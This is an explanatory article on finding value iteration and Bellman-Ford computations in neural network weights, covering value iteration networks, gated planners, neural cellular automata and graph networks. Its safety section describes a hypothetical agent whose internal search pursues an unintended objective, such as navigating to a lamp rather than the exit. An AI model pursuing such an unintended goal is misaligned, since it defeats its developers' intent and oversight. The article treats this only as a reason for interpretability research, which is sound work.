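# Detecting value iteration in neural network weights as a sign of internal search

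## What value iteration is and why anyone looks for it inside a network

Value iteration is a planning method that finds the best action in every situation when the rules of the world are already known. It assigns each situation a number, the total reward an agent can expect from there onward, and keeps updating each number using those of neighbouring situations until the numbers stop changing. The mathematician Richard Bellman devised it in the 1950s, and courses in robotics and reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) still teach it.

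Researchers have since found computations that resemble value iteration in neural networks that nobody programmed to plan. These networks learned from rewards or from solved examples, and their methods are hard to recover because they are spread across thousands or millions of weights. Researchers try because a network that plans internally may act in new situations in ways that its behavior in training didn't predict.

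### States, values and the Bellman backup

Value iteration applies to a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. A *state* is one complete situation, such as a robot's position on a map. An *action* is a move available in that state, which leads to a next state, either with certainty or with some probability. A *reward* is the number the agent receives for the move. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state.

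Later rewards count for less. The *discount*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives *k* moves from now counts for γ^k of its face value. The *value function* assigns each state the total future reward expected from it, discounted in this way. Under the best possible policy, these values have to agree with one another: a state is worth whatever its best action pays at once, plus the discounted worth of the place where that action leads. This consistency condition is the Bellman equation. As the textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming* points out, value iteration simply turns the equation into an instruction:

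$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big]$$

Here *R(s,a)* is the immediate reward for action *a* in state *s*, and *P(s'|s,a)* is the probability of landing in *s'*. The sum averages over the states the action might lead to, and the maximum keeps the value of the best action. Updating one state this way is a *Bellman backup*, and updating every state once is a *sweep*.

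Value iteration converges from any starting estimates because each sweep shrinks the bound on the error. Suppose every estimate is wrong by at most *e*. A backup multiplies the neighbours' estimates by γ, which reduces their error to at most γ*e*, and picking the largest of several options cannot increase it. After *k* sweeps the error is at most γ^k *e*, so with γ at 0.9, 22 sweeps are enough to cut it to a tenth. A discount closer to 1 makes the method slower, and *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) describes a family of problems in which the number of sweeps needed grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ) × log(1/(1−γ)). A network with a fixed number of layers can't keep adding sweeps as an ordinary program can, so any value iteration inside it may stop short of the answer.

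### A corridor of five squares

An agent can step left or right along a row of five squares, labelled A to E. A wall stops it from moving left of A, so trying to do so leaves it on A. Entering E gives a reward of 1 and ends the walk. Every other move gives a reward of 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and all values start at 0. E's value stays at 0 because the agent can't earn any more reward after reaching it.

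| After sweep | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first sweep, only D has a move that earns a reward, so its value becomes 1. In the second, a step right from C earns no immediate reward but leads to D, so C gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. B gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the third sweep, and A gets 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 in the fourth. A fifth sweep changes nothing, and the method stops. The agent can now choose each move by comparing values. At B, a step right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a step left is worth 0.9 × 0.729, about 0.66, so it goes right.

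After *k* sweeps from zero, the values are correct for an agent with exactly *k* moves left, even if they haven't converged. A's value of zero after three sweeps is correct because three moves from A only get the agent as far as D.

In the table, values spread one square per sweep because every backup uses the numbers from the sweep before, which requires two copies of the values, old and new. The same textbook's pages on *Dynamic Programming* also describe an in-place version, in which each new number overwrites the old one immediately. Running that version on the corridor from D back to A fills in everything in a single sweep, while running it from A to D again spreads the values one square per sweep. A layer of a neural network normally computes all its outputs at once from the previous layer, as in the two-copy version, so people who look for value iteration in networks look for values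 that spread step by step.

The particular numbers are less of a fingerprint than they seem. Bertram, Yang and Wei (2018), in *Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards*, proved a general formula for worlds with one rewarding state, no chance in the moves, and no end to the walk:

$$V(s) = \gamma^{\delta(s,g)} \cdot \frac{r}{1-\gamma^{\phi}}$$

The exponent δ(s,g) is the number of moves from *s* to the rewarding state *g*, *r* is the reward there, and φ is the length of the shortest round trip from *g*. If the walk along the corridor did not end at E, the agent could step back to D and return for another reward, a round trip of two moves. The constant would then be 1/(1−0.81), about 5.26, and every number in the corridor would be several times larger. The ratio between neighbours would stay the same, with each square still worth 0.9 of the next one along.

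Most of the work in the table is also wasted. Four sweeps over four squares make sixteen backups, and only four of them changed a number. *Topological Value Iteration Algorithms* (2014) criticizes the method in general for performing backups blindly over the whole state space. Programmers have good reason to avoid this waste, but a network that updates every location in parallel has less to gain from a better schedule, because the wasted backups add no running time.

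### Shortest paths by the same scheme

Value iteration belongs to *dynamic programming*, the family of methods that solve a problem by combining stored solutions of its smaller subproblems. Another member is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from one source to every node of a network of roads. Bellman's *On a routing problem* (1956) dealt with a set of cities and the travel times between them, and gave a procedure that finishes within a number of rounds known in advance. In the notation of Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, the update is

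$$d_u \leftarrow \min\Big(d_u,\; \min_{v \in N(u)} \big(d_v + w_{v \to u}\big)\Big)$$

where *d* is the current distance estimate, *N(u)* is the set of *u*'s neighbours and *w* is the length of the connecting edge. The source starts at 0 and everything else at infinity.

If E is the source of the corridor and every step has length 1, D gets distance 1 in the first sweep, C gets 2 in the second, B gets 3 in the third, and A gets 4 in the fourth. Replacing each distance *d* with 0.9^(*d*−1) gives the value table. Adding one step of distance becomes multiplying by 0.9, and infinity becomes 0. Shorter distances become larger values, so the minimum becomes a maximum. Every row converts exactly, including the unfinished ones, so the two algorithms do the same computation in different units.

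The conversion relies on deterministic moves and a single reward. If an action can lead to several states, a state no longer has a single path length, and the backup has to average over each action's outcomes before choosing the best action. *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2017) treats value iteration for problems with uncertain moves as an extension of Bellman-Ford.

A semiring is a number system with a suitable pair of combining operations. Ordinary arithmetic uses multiplication and addition, while Bellman-Ford uses addition and minimum. Dudzik and Veličković see this difference as the basic obstacle to matching networks with dynamic programming, since networks consist mostly of ordinary multiplication and addition. A network that runs Bellman-Ford or value iteration must compute a minimum or maximum, exactly or approximately, so anyone reading its weights can look for the parts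 that do this.

A third relative, Dijkstra's algorithm, helps to explain the moving front. *Dijkstra Revisited* (LaValle, 2020) sorts the states in the middle of a run into three groups, which are those no path has reached, whose cost is still infinite; those whose cost is final; and those in between, whose cost is finite but may still fall. Dijkstra's algorithm keeps a list of the in-between states and works only on them. Value iteration goes over all states on every pass, though only the in-between ones can change. LaValle argues that the slower method is worth learning because it extends easily to chance, continuous spaces and games, where keeping such a list can be impractical or impossible.

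### Other processes that spread as waves

*Wavefront propagation* is any process that spreads outward from a goal, one neighbourhood per step. Value iteration is one example. Two simpler processes look much the same superficially, so anyone who claims to have found value iteration in a network has to rule them out.

*Breadth-first flooding* marks the goal as reached, then its neighbours, then theirs, storing one bit per square, reached or not reached. If it also records the step at which it reaches each square, it has computed each square's distance from the goal. *Wavefront propagation algorithms* (LaValle, 2020) shows that when all moves cost the same, the first wave to reach a state gives its optimal cost. On an ordinary maze with one exit, flooding with a step counter therefore agrees with Bellman-Ford at every square and every step. Without the counter, all squares end up marked the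 same, and only the order in which they were reached shows the route.

*Diffusion* spreads values as heat spreads, with each square taking the average of its neighbours, where value iteration would take the best of them. In reinforcement learning, this averaging computes the value of moving at random, and *Dynamic Programming* notes that its update differs from value iteration's only in lacking the maximum. On the corridor, averaging also advances one square per sweep, so D gets 0.5 in the first sweep and C gets 0.225 in the second. But these values keep rising in later sweeps, and they settle at about 0.71, 0.47, 0.34 and 0.27 for D, C, B and A. Under value iteration, each of these squares gets its final value in the sweep that first reaches it.

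An agent can navigate well by diffusion. *Path Planning Using Laplace's Equation* (Connolly, Burns and Weiss, 1990) guides robots with the equation for steady heat flow, which produces none of the false low points where robots following simpler fields get stuck. The textbook's example is a four-by-four grid in which each move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a corner exit. The values for random movement run from −14 to −22, and the values for the best movement run from −1 to −3. But an agent that always steps towards the best of the random-movement values still takes a shortest route from every square, so its movements would not reveal which set of values it had computed.

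Making A a second exit, which ends the walk and pays 0.7, separates all of these processes. Value iteration gives B the value 0.7 in the first sweep, with a step left as the best move. Two sweeps later, the reward at E reaches B with a discounted value of 0.81, so B's value rises and its best move changes to a step right. A flood from both exits reaches B from A first and never changes the move it set there. Averaging settles at about 0.64 for C, which values a step right from B at 0.58 against 0.7 for a step left, so the agent goes left. Only value iteration sends the agent to the better exit. The revision at B, where a larger value from further away replaces an earlier one, distinguishes it from the other processes.

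### What there is to look at in a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its *weights* are numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterward. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from each input. A typical unit multiplies the activations it receives by its weights, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

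In a *convolutional* layer, the activations form grids, called *channels*, that line up with the input image or map. The layer computes each location of a channel from a small patch of its input around the same location. It does this with a small block of weights called a *kernel*, which is the same everywhere on the grid. With a kernel three squares wide, information can travel one square per layer. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018) states that the longest path over which information can travel therefore grows in proportion to the number of times the layer is repeated.

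*Recurrence* means running the same weights again on their own output, so that one layer can act as many layers. Convolution and recurrence together give a local update that is identical at every location and repeats over time. Value iteration on a grid also fits this description, and Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) wrote the algorithm in that form in *Value Iteration Networks*. The resemblance is a reason to look for value iteration inside such a network, but it doesn't by itself show that the network performs it, because flooding and diffusion fit the same description.

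Researchers commonly use two tools to find out what activations mean. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the distance to the exit, from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A *causal intervention* tests whether the network uses it. The researcher overwrites or deletes part of the computation and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. In the corridor, a researcher could replace C's value with a large one while the agent stands at D, and see whether the agent turns round.

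### Why look, and why in the weights

A network trained on thousands of corridors in which the exit is always at the right-hand end, under a green lamp, might learn only to step right. It might instead learn to plan a route to the exit, or to plan a route to the lamp. All three strategies score perfectly in training. If the exit is then moved to the left, the lamp stays on the right, and some walls are added, the network that only steps right soon gets stuck against a wall. The network that plans a route to the lamp competently navigates around the walls to the wrong place. This second kind of failure worries people who study AI safety, because an agent with *internal search*, one that generates and compares possible actions or plans before it acts, may use that ability to pursue an objective its developers did not intend. Some researchers call such a system a mesa-optimizer, though the term's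 definition is disputed.

Good behaviour does not show whether a network is planning. Tamar and colleagues found that standard convolutional networks easily learned to solve a set of training maps but did poorly on new ones, which they took as a sign that the networks had learned something other than planning. Success on new maps would be some evidence of planning, but it would not be conclusive. Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough network with enough training data could in principle map every task straight to its best action without planning.

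*Activation-level evidence*, which comes from the numbers a network computes on particular inputs, is more direct and can be strong. If a probe recovered 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, appearing in the right order, and an intervention then redirected the agent, most people would be convinced that the network runs value iteration in that corridor. The result would be weaker evidence about a corridor of fifty squares, or one with two exits. A network might plan in small mazes and fall back on habits in large ones, or plan only when some rare feature is present, and a researcher who never tests that feature would miss the planning.

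A network's weights are the same on every input. If someone could show from the kernels and nonlinearities that each pass of a layer discounts the values of every location's neighbours and keeps the highest, the result would hold for corridors of any length and any arrangement of exits, including those nobody thought to test, as long as the activations stay in the range where the argument holds. A pattern in the trained weights that would identify an algorithm on all inputs is a *weight-level signature*.

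The drawback of studying weights is that they are unlabelled. A network could store distances, discounted values or some stretched version of either, and could spread them over many channels. Even networks designed to perform value iteration can be hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues did a preliminary inspection of the weights of value iteration networks to learn why they did so well on one type of maze, but found no explanation. And even if a layer performs perfect Bellman backups, it affects the agent's behaviour only if later layers use the result to choose an action, and showing that they do takes separate evidence.

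Whether we can detect value iteration, or a similar algorithm, from a network's trained weights depends partly on mathematics and partly on how messy trained networks are. The important questions for safety are how strongly such a finding would show that an agent searches internally, and what it would reveal about the objective of that search.

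## Networks built or hand-coded to run value iteration

Some researchers have built value iteration into a network, and others have hand-coded weights that run a closely related algorithm. These networks are known positives, so anyone building a detector can test it on them first. Their weights vary a good deal, even though the algorithms are nearly the same.

### The corridor as kernels

The corridor from A to E needs only two small kernels. Suppose one channel holds the five values and another holds the rewards, with a 1 at E and 0 elsewhere. Each kernel covers a square and its two neighbours:

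| Action channel | Weights on values (left, same, right) | Weights on rewards (left, same, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Step left | 0.9, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Step right | 0, 0, 0.9 | 0, 0, 1 |

A *shift kernel* like this copies the value of a neighbouring square and multiplies it by the discount. The two action channels hold the values of stepping left and right from every square. Taking the larger of the two at each square completes the Bellman backup, and applying the same kernels to the result starts the next sweep.

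Ordinary units can compute a maximum, although it is not a weighted sum. The larger of *a* and *b* is *a* plus the difference *b* − *a*, with that difference set to zero if it is negative.

These kernels don't quite reproduce the original table, because they are the same at every square and so cannot represent that the walk ends at E. E picks up 0.9 from D in the second sweep, and D rises to 1.81 in the third. The values keep growing until they match those for the corridor where the agent can step back from E and collect the reward again, with 5.26 at D. The best moves stay the same. A programmer who wants the original numbers has to reset E to zero after every sweep.

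Walls cause a similar problem. If C becomes a wall, the kernels still carry the reward through it, and B still ends up at 0.81. The programmer can prevent this without changing the kernels by setting the reward for entering C to −1. A step right from B is then worth −1 + 0.81 = −0.19, less than the 0 for stepping left. A penalty of 0.5 would be too small, because the step would still be worth 0.31 and the agent would plan a route through the wall.

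On a two-dimensional map, each kernel is a three-by-three block whose only nonzero weight is off-centre. Tamar and colleagues started one of their experiments from weights like these. Their kernel for moving north-west had the discount factor in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

### Value Iteration Networks

In most of their experiments, Tamar and colleagues fixed only the network's structure and learned the weights through training. Their value iteration network (VIN) starts with a small convolutional network that turns a picture of the map into a grid of rewards. A planning block then applies its kernels to the rewards and values, takes the maximum across the action channels, and repeats this *K* times. A last layer takes the values of the action channels at the agent's square and turns them into a probability for each move.

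Larger maps need more steps of value iteration for information about the goal to reach the agent's position, so Tamar and colleagues used 10 steps for 8×8 maps, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28. The agent had eight possible moves and the planning block had ten action channels, so a channel did not have to represent a single move.

The network was trained on 5,000 random maps, with seven shortest routes on each, to predict the next move along a route. The rewards and kernels were not specified in advance. Training works backwards from each wrong prediction to calculate how every weight contributed to it. This works in the planning block because a convolution is only multiplication and addition, and a maximum passes the correction to the action with the highest value. The corrections pass back through all *K* steps to the kernels and the reward map, so training in effect adjusts the planning problem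 until its solution gives the right moves.

The learned rewards were strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal, and slightly negative everywhere else. The resulting values peaked at the goal and rose towards it around the obstacles. Lee and colleagues found the same large penalties on walls when they trained VINs on mazes, and they describe them as a workaround. A kernel that is the same everywhere can't represent a wall as a move that fails, so the network instead learns a penalty large enough to rule the move out, like the −1 at C. The small negative reward elsewhere penalizes each step. The training examples contained moves but no rewards, so the network learned its own rewards, and they define a different problem from the real one.

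Tamar and colleagues compared the VIN with two *reactive* networks, which have no planning block. One was a five-layer convolutional network, and the other was a fully convolutional network whose first filter spans the whole map, so information about the goal reaches every square at once. The table shows the share of new maps on which each network reached the goal.

| Map size | VIN | Convolutional | Fully convolutional |
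|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the fully convolutional network was slightly better than the VIN at predicting single moves, with an error of 0.09 against 0.11, but it completed far fewer routes. Tamar and colleagues attribute this to the VIN making its mistakes where they matter less. The gap in completed routes was wider when they trained the networks by reward instead of from examples. On 16×16 maps, the VIN reached the goal 82.5% of the time and the convolutional network 33.1%, even though the convolutional network trained for twice as many iterations.

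The VIN is also much deeper than the networks it was compared with, which might explain its success. Tamar and colleagues tested this by untying the weights, so that each of the *K* steps had its own kernels. On 16×16 maps, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 95.6% with all the training data, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of it. Reusing the same kernels therefore helps, especially when data are scarce. But the untied network still did clearly better than the reactive ones, so much of the advantage must come from the rest of the design. A network could evidently plan quite well with different weights at every layer, and anyone reading its weights would then have to check each layer separately.

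The VIN's advantage over a reactive network was smaller outside grid tasks. In one experiment, the agent had to find a target page by following links on a version of Wikipedia for schools, and the VIN planned over a small graph of the site's main categories. Starting from the root page, the VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries and the reactive network on 1,025. Starting from random pages, the VIN succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries and the reactive network on 304.

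Tamar and colleagues published pictures of the learned rewards and values, but not of the learned kernels. The pictures are good evidence that the planning block does something useful, but they don't establish that training produced clean shift kernels, which weren't necessary with ten channels for eight moves.

### Planning without the Bellman form

Lee and colleagues questioned whether the Bellman structure was needed. A VIN is an unusual recurrent network because it stores only one number per square and its only nonlinear operation is a maximum across channels. Their gated path planning network (GPPN) instead stores 150 numbers per square and updates them with a long short-term memory (LSTM). An LSTM is a standard recurrent unit whose learned gates control how much old memory to keep and how much new input to add.

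On 15×15 mazes with four possible moves, the GPPN found shortest routes from 99.2% of squares, against 93.9% for the VIN. The VIN was further behind when there was less training data. With 10,000 training mazes the GPPN scored 97.8% and the VIN 90.3%, and with 100,000 they scored 99.9% and 97.3%. This is the opposite of what one would expect, since built-in knowledge of planning ought to help most when data is scarce. Lee and colleagues suggest that the VIN's structure may not help networks generalize, or that VINs are so hard to train that any benefit disappears. Their results support the second explanation at least in part, since the VIN's scores fluctuated during training and varied more between runs.

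The GPPN also scored 93.0% with kernels 11 squares wide and only five steps, close to the VIN's best result, which took 20 steps. A kernel that wide carries information five squares in each direction at every step, so a method that looks for a front advancing one square at a time would not find one in this network.

A smaller experiment in the same paper tests more directly whether these networks compute values. Lee and colleagues built a *Hyper-VIN*, which generates a separate kernel for each square from the map, so that a wall can have different kernels from an open square. This network could represent exact value iteration. They limited every method to 20 steps and measured how often it found shortest routes:

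| Method | Four-direction moves | Turn, then move forward |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-VIN | 75.1% | 77.6% |
| VIN | 85.8% | 97.8% |
| Exact value iteration | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPPN | 98.9% | 98.1% |

The Hyper-VIN did worse than the exact algorithm on both kinds of maze, so training may not find value iteration even when a network can represent it. In the right-hand column, the VIN, with kernels three squares wide, beat exact value iteration by more than 12 points, so it can't have been running the textbook algorithm on the true maze. One possible explanation is that the exact method uses up steps on turning, while learned kernels can treat a turn and a move as a single step. The VIN would then still be doing value iteration, but on its own simplified version of the maze.

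Lee and colleagues conclude that good path planning doesn't require the built-in structure of VINs, and the scores support this. The scores don't show what the GPPN computes instead, and Lee and colleagues did not decode its memory, which has ample room at each square for values, distances or a list of blocked directions. For someone reading weights, a missing maximum over action channels is poor evidence that a network doesn't plan.

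### Thousands of layers

Long routes need many sweeps, and plain VINs are very hard to train with hundreds of layers. In *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report that on 25×25 mazes, a 30-layer VIN reached the goal less than 10% of the time when the shortest route was longer than 120 moves. A 300-layer VIN also performed poorly. Gradients tend to vanish or explode as they pass back through so many layers, and the maximum makes this worse by passing them only through the highest-valued action.

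The highway value iteration network (*highway VIN*) adds shortcuts between distant layers. It also adds modules that take partly random actions during training so that corrections reach more of the network. After training, these modules always take the best action, as an ordinary VIN does. A gate also discards any result worse than a plain Bellman backup would give. The network trained successfully with hundreds of layers.

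Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, argue that the single shared kernel also limits VINs on large mazes, because moving towards a wall and moving towards an open square have different results. Their *dynamic transition VIN* (DT-VIN) generates each square's kernels from the three-by-three patch of map around it. During training, they also checked the outputs of intermediate layers, but only those deep enough for the goal's reward to have reached the start.

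This table gives the share of mazes in which each network reached the goal, using the best depth for each:

| Maze size and shortest route | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35×35, 200–300 moves | 0% | 0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| 100×100, 1–600 moves | 45.1% | 75.7% | 69.1% | almost 100% |
| 100×100, 600–1,200 moves | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 100×100, 1,200–1,800 moves | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

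The comparison somewhat disadvantages the GPPN, which ran out of memory beyond 600 layers on the largest mazes. Still, the DT-VIN results show that a network built around Bellman backups can plan routes of well over a thousand moves.

The DT-VIN's central idea is close to the Hyper-VIN's, which failed six years earlier. Much of the difference in results seems to come from training. Wang and colleagues force the generated weights to be positive and sum to one, as probabilities do. When they removed this constraint, the network failed on every task. So a poor result from a network that could run value iteration may only mean that nobody has yet found a way to train it.

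In a DT-VIN, the kernels that move values around are activations that the network computes anew for each map, so they can't be read directly from the weights. The network has only 324 trained weights (81 for each of four actions), which it uses to compute the kernels. To prove that it performs Bellman backups on every map, one would have to show that these weights produce the right kernels for every possible patch of walls and open squares.

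A network can also use fewer layers and have each one do more. In *Unrolling Dynamic Programming via Graph Filters*, Rozada, Rey and colleagues (2025) built a network called BellNet from policy iteration, a method related to value iteration that alternates between evaluating the current policy and switching to better actions. A policy's value is the sum of its expected rewards, with coefficients of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on if the discount is 0.9. BellNet keeps this sum but learns the coefficients, and it replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth approximation. Value iteration is the special case that looks one move ahead in each layer, with the usual discount and a true maximum.

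On a small grid with cliffs to avoid, BellNet found the best policy with 4 layers, while policy iteration needed 10 rounds. Each layer looked 5 or 10 moves ahead, so the four layers looked much further ahead than four sweeps of value iteration would. As in Tamar and colleagues' test, sharing the same coefficients across layers worked better than learning separate ones. BellNet also found the best policy on a rearranged grid without retraining, but its users supply the transition probabilities, so it doesn't have to learn how moves work. Its coefficients need not be powers of any discount, so searching its weights for a sequence such as 1, 0.9 and 0.81 could fail even though the network was built from the Bellman equation.

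### Flooding by hand, and what training finds instead

These planners have the value iteration backup, or a close variant of it, and its repetition built in by design. They can show what the pattern looks like in weights, but not that ordinary training would produce it, because training only had to set the parameter values. A fairer test needs an architecture that can implement a known algorithm but doesn't impose it.

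*Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (Earle, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) describes something close to a network hand-coded to run value iteration. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all repeatedly apply the same small rule to their neighbourhood. This amounts to running a convolutional layer repeatedly on its own output. Earle and colleagues first wrote the weights for breadth-first flooding by hand, then trained similar networks from scratch.

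The hand-written flood uses a cross-shaped kernel:

$$W_T = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

For each square, the network's kernel sums the flood values of that square and its four neighbours. The network then clips the total to between 0 and 1, so one flooded neighbour is enough to flood a square. For a wall, the network also adds −6 to the total before clipping. The kernel contributes at most 5, so a wall always stays dry. The −6 serves the same purpose as a VIN's penalty on walls, but it is certain to be large enough on any map because flood values never exceed 1.

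A second channel counts how long each square has been flooded. The count is highest at the source and falls by one with each move away, so it slopes like a value function, except that a value function falls by a constant ratio. The network floods from the start and the goal at the same time. Once the two floods meet, four more kernels, each with a weight on one neighbour, compare these counts to trace the route.

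The kernels that trace the route look much like shift kernels but only compare neighbouring counts, so finding shift kernels in a network's weights isn't enough to identify a Bellman backup. The flood computes a maximum by clipping the sum of the neighbours, which gives the same answer as taking the largest of them when every number is 0 or 1. A search for separate action channels followed by a maximum operation would miss this.

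Earle and colleagues trained their networks on 10,000 random 16×16 mazes, with the finished route as the target. The best small network, which reused the same weights at each step and had about 22,000 parameters, drew the route perfectly in 96.9% of new mazes. On a scale where drawing nothing scores zero, its accuracy was 96.6% on those mazes and 88.8% on 32×32 mazes. Training was unreliable at several other network sizes, where results varied so widely across five runs that some must have failed almost completely.

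The successful networks learned a different method from the hand-written flood, although the flood would have fitted into a network of this type with a few extra channels. In the example that Earle and colleagues show, the network first activates every open square, then strengthens the squares between start and goal while the rest fade.

More recent automata behave similarly. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained a neural cellular automaton with about 10,000 parameters that solved every test maze, including 201×201 mazes on which it ran for 13,000 steps. Its cells explore many paths in parallel, and then waves travel back from the dead ends and erase them. When a maze has only one route, erasing all the dead ends leaves the solution, so the automaton doesn't need to compute values or distances.

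On mazes with several routes, Etcheverry and colleagues show a network settling on a valid route, then replacing it with a shorter one, and then with the shortest. Value iteration revises its answer in this way, unlike simple flooding. But they show this revision only in the drawn route. They don't establish that any cell stores a value, and a different kind of trial and error could produce the same sequence.

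Newer designs may also leave less of a pattern to find. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (Spitznagel and Keuper, 2026) describes a network in which each cell calculates from its current state which nearby positions to read, and how strongly. These choices can change at every step, so no fixed kernel records which squares are neighbours, although a researcher can still inspect the chosen positions while the network runs. Spitznagel and Keuper report better results than earlier methods on 30×30 mazes, so a network can get better at solving mazes while its weights look less like the two kernels of the corridor.

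## Graph networks whose weights provably or measurably run Bellman-Ford

The automata that Earle and colleagues trained on mazes learned something other than breadth-first flooding, although they had nearly everything they needed to learn it. Graph neural networks trained on shortest paths give a more encouraging result. Researchers have proved that one family of these networks must learn the Bellman-Ford algorithm if trained well enough. Others then examined a trained network of this kind and found the algorithm in ten of its 18,240 connections.

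### Message passing and algorithmic alignment

A graph neural network takes a set of nodes and edges as input, such as towns and the roads between them. It stores a list of numbers for each node, called the node's *embedding*. In every layer, each node receives a message from each of its neighbours, which a small network computes from the neighbour's embedding and the length of the connecting edge. The layer then merges the messages that reach each node, for example by adding them or keeping the smallest, and another small network uses the result to update the node's embedding. This procedure is called *message passing*. Every node uses the same small networks, just as every square of a grid uses the same kernel, so one trained network can run on a graph of any size. After *k* layers, a node's embedding can depend on nodes up to *k* edges away.

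Bellman-Ford has the same structure as a graph network. Each node's embedding is a single number, its current distance estimate. Each message is the neighbour's estimate plus the edge length, and merging keeps the smallest message. Other dynamic programming algorithms fit this structure too, with subproblems as nodes and their solutions as messages.

Xu, Li and colleagues built a theory of *algorithmic alignment* on this resemblance in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019). Informally, a network aligns with an algorithm if the algorithm splits into parts that the network's modules can each model easily, as the survey *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021) puts it. A graph network that keeps the smallest message only has to learn to add two numbers, because its architecture already supplies the loop over neighbours and the minimum. A fully connected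 network could represent the same function, but it would have to learn the loop and the minimum from examples too. The 2019 paper's main theorem links better alignment to better generalization, in the sense that the network needs fewer training examples, as The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* explains.

Dudzik and Veličković later used category theory and abstract algebra to extend the connection between graph networks and dynamic programming beyond individual algorithms such as Bellman-Ford. According to *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), however, the exact connection still lacked a full formal account.

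Alignment is a property of an architecture before training. It makes Bellman-Ford easy to learn, but an aligned network could still fit its training examples in some other way, so alignment alone doesn't predict the trained weights.

### A Bellman-Ford step in five parameters

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, worked out what the weights must look like. They began with about the smallest graph network that can run one step of the algorithm:

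$$d'_v = \sigma\Big(w_2 \min_{u} \sigma\big(W_{11}\, d_u + W_{12}\, e_{uv} + b_1\big) + b_2\Big)$$

Here *d* is a node's current distance, *e* is the length of an edge, and σ is the *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The minimum runs over the node's neighbours and the node itself, which counts as a neighbour at distance zero. The five trained parameters are three weights and two *biases*, constants the network adds to a sum.

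If nothing inside a ReLU is negative and w₂ is positive, w₂ can move inside the minimum. The network then computes the smallest value of w₂W₁₁*d* + w₂W₁₂*e* + (w₂b₁ + b₂). This is exactly a Bellman-Ford step when

$$w_2W_{11} = w_2W_{12} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad w_2b_1 + b_2 = 0$$

Many different sets of weights satisfy these equations. Take the corridor again, with E as the source and every step of length 1. After one sweep D is at distance 1, and the unreached squares hold 100 as a stand-in for infinity. In the next sweep C should get distance 2. The table shows four settings that all satisfy the equations:

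| Setting | W₁₁ and W₁₂ | b₁ | w₂ | b₂ | Smallest message at C | C's new distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rescaled and shifted | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | −6 | 4 | 2 |
| Negative weights | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative first bias | 1 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The "all weights 1" and "rescaled and shifted" networks give the same answer on every graph but share no parameter values, so a search for weights equal to 1 would miss the rescaled network. The signature of Bellman-Ford is in the products of weights across layers, which stay the same if one layer's weights are doubled and the next layer's are halved.

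The other two settings fail because of the ReLUs. With negative weights, every message becomes zero. With a negative first bias, the network outputs 3 for every distance below 3 and the correct distance for everything above, so the fault would hardly show up in a test on graphs with long edges. A full check of the weights therefore has to confirm that w₂ is positive and b₁ is not negative.

Nerem and colleagues then proved that eight tiny training graphs are enough to force the correct setting. Four of the graphs have a source and one other node, joined by an edge of length *a*. The correct output for the other node is *a*, and the network outputs w₂W₁₂*a* + (w₂b₁ + b₂), which is linear in *a*. If this output is correct at two different lengths, the slope w₂W₁₂ must be 1 and the intercept w₂b₁ + b₂ must be 0. The other four graphs add a second edge of length zero and start with the middle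 node already at distance *a*. They fix w₂W₁₁ in the same way.

Two graphs of each type would be enough to determine the line if the ReLU and the minimum never interfered. The stand-in for infinity could be the smallest value in the minimum, or the ReLU could cut a message to zero. In either case the output would not depend on *a*, and a constant output can be right for only one length. Each kind of interference can therefore make at most one graph in a group of four unusable, which leaves at least two.

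The argument still holds when the outputs have small errors. If every output on the eight graphs is within ε/20 of the correct distance, then on any graph the network's one-step distances are off by at most ε times the true distance, plus ε. For example, if the training outputs are accurate to 0.005, ε is 0.1, and a true distance of 50 comes out between 44.9 and 55.1. When Nerem and colleagues trained the five-parameter network by ordinary gradient descent, the products of its weights converged to the predicted values.

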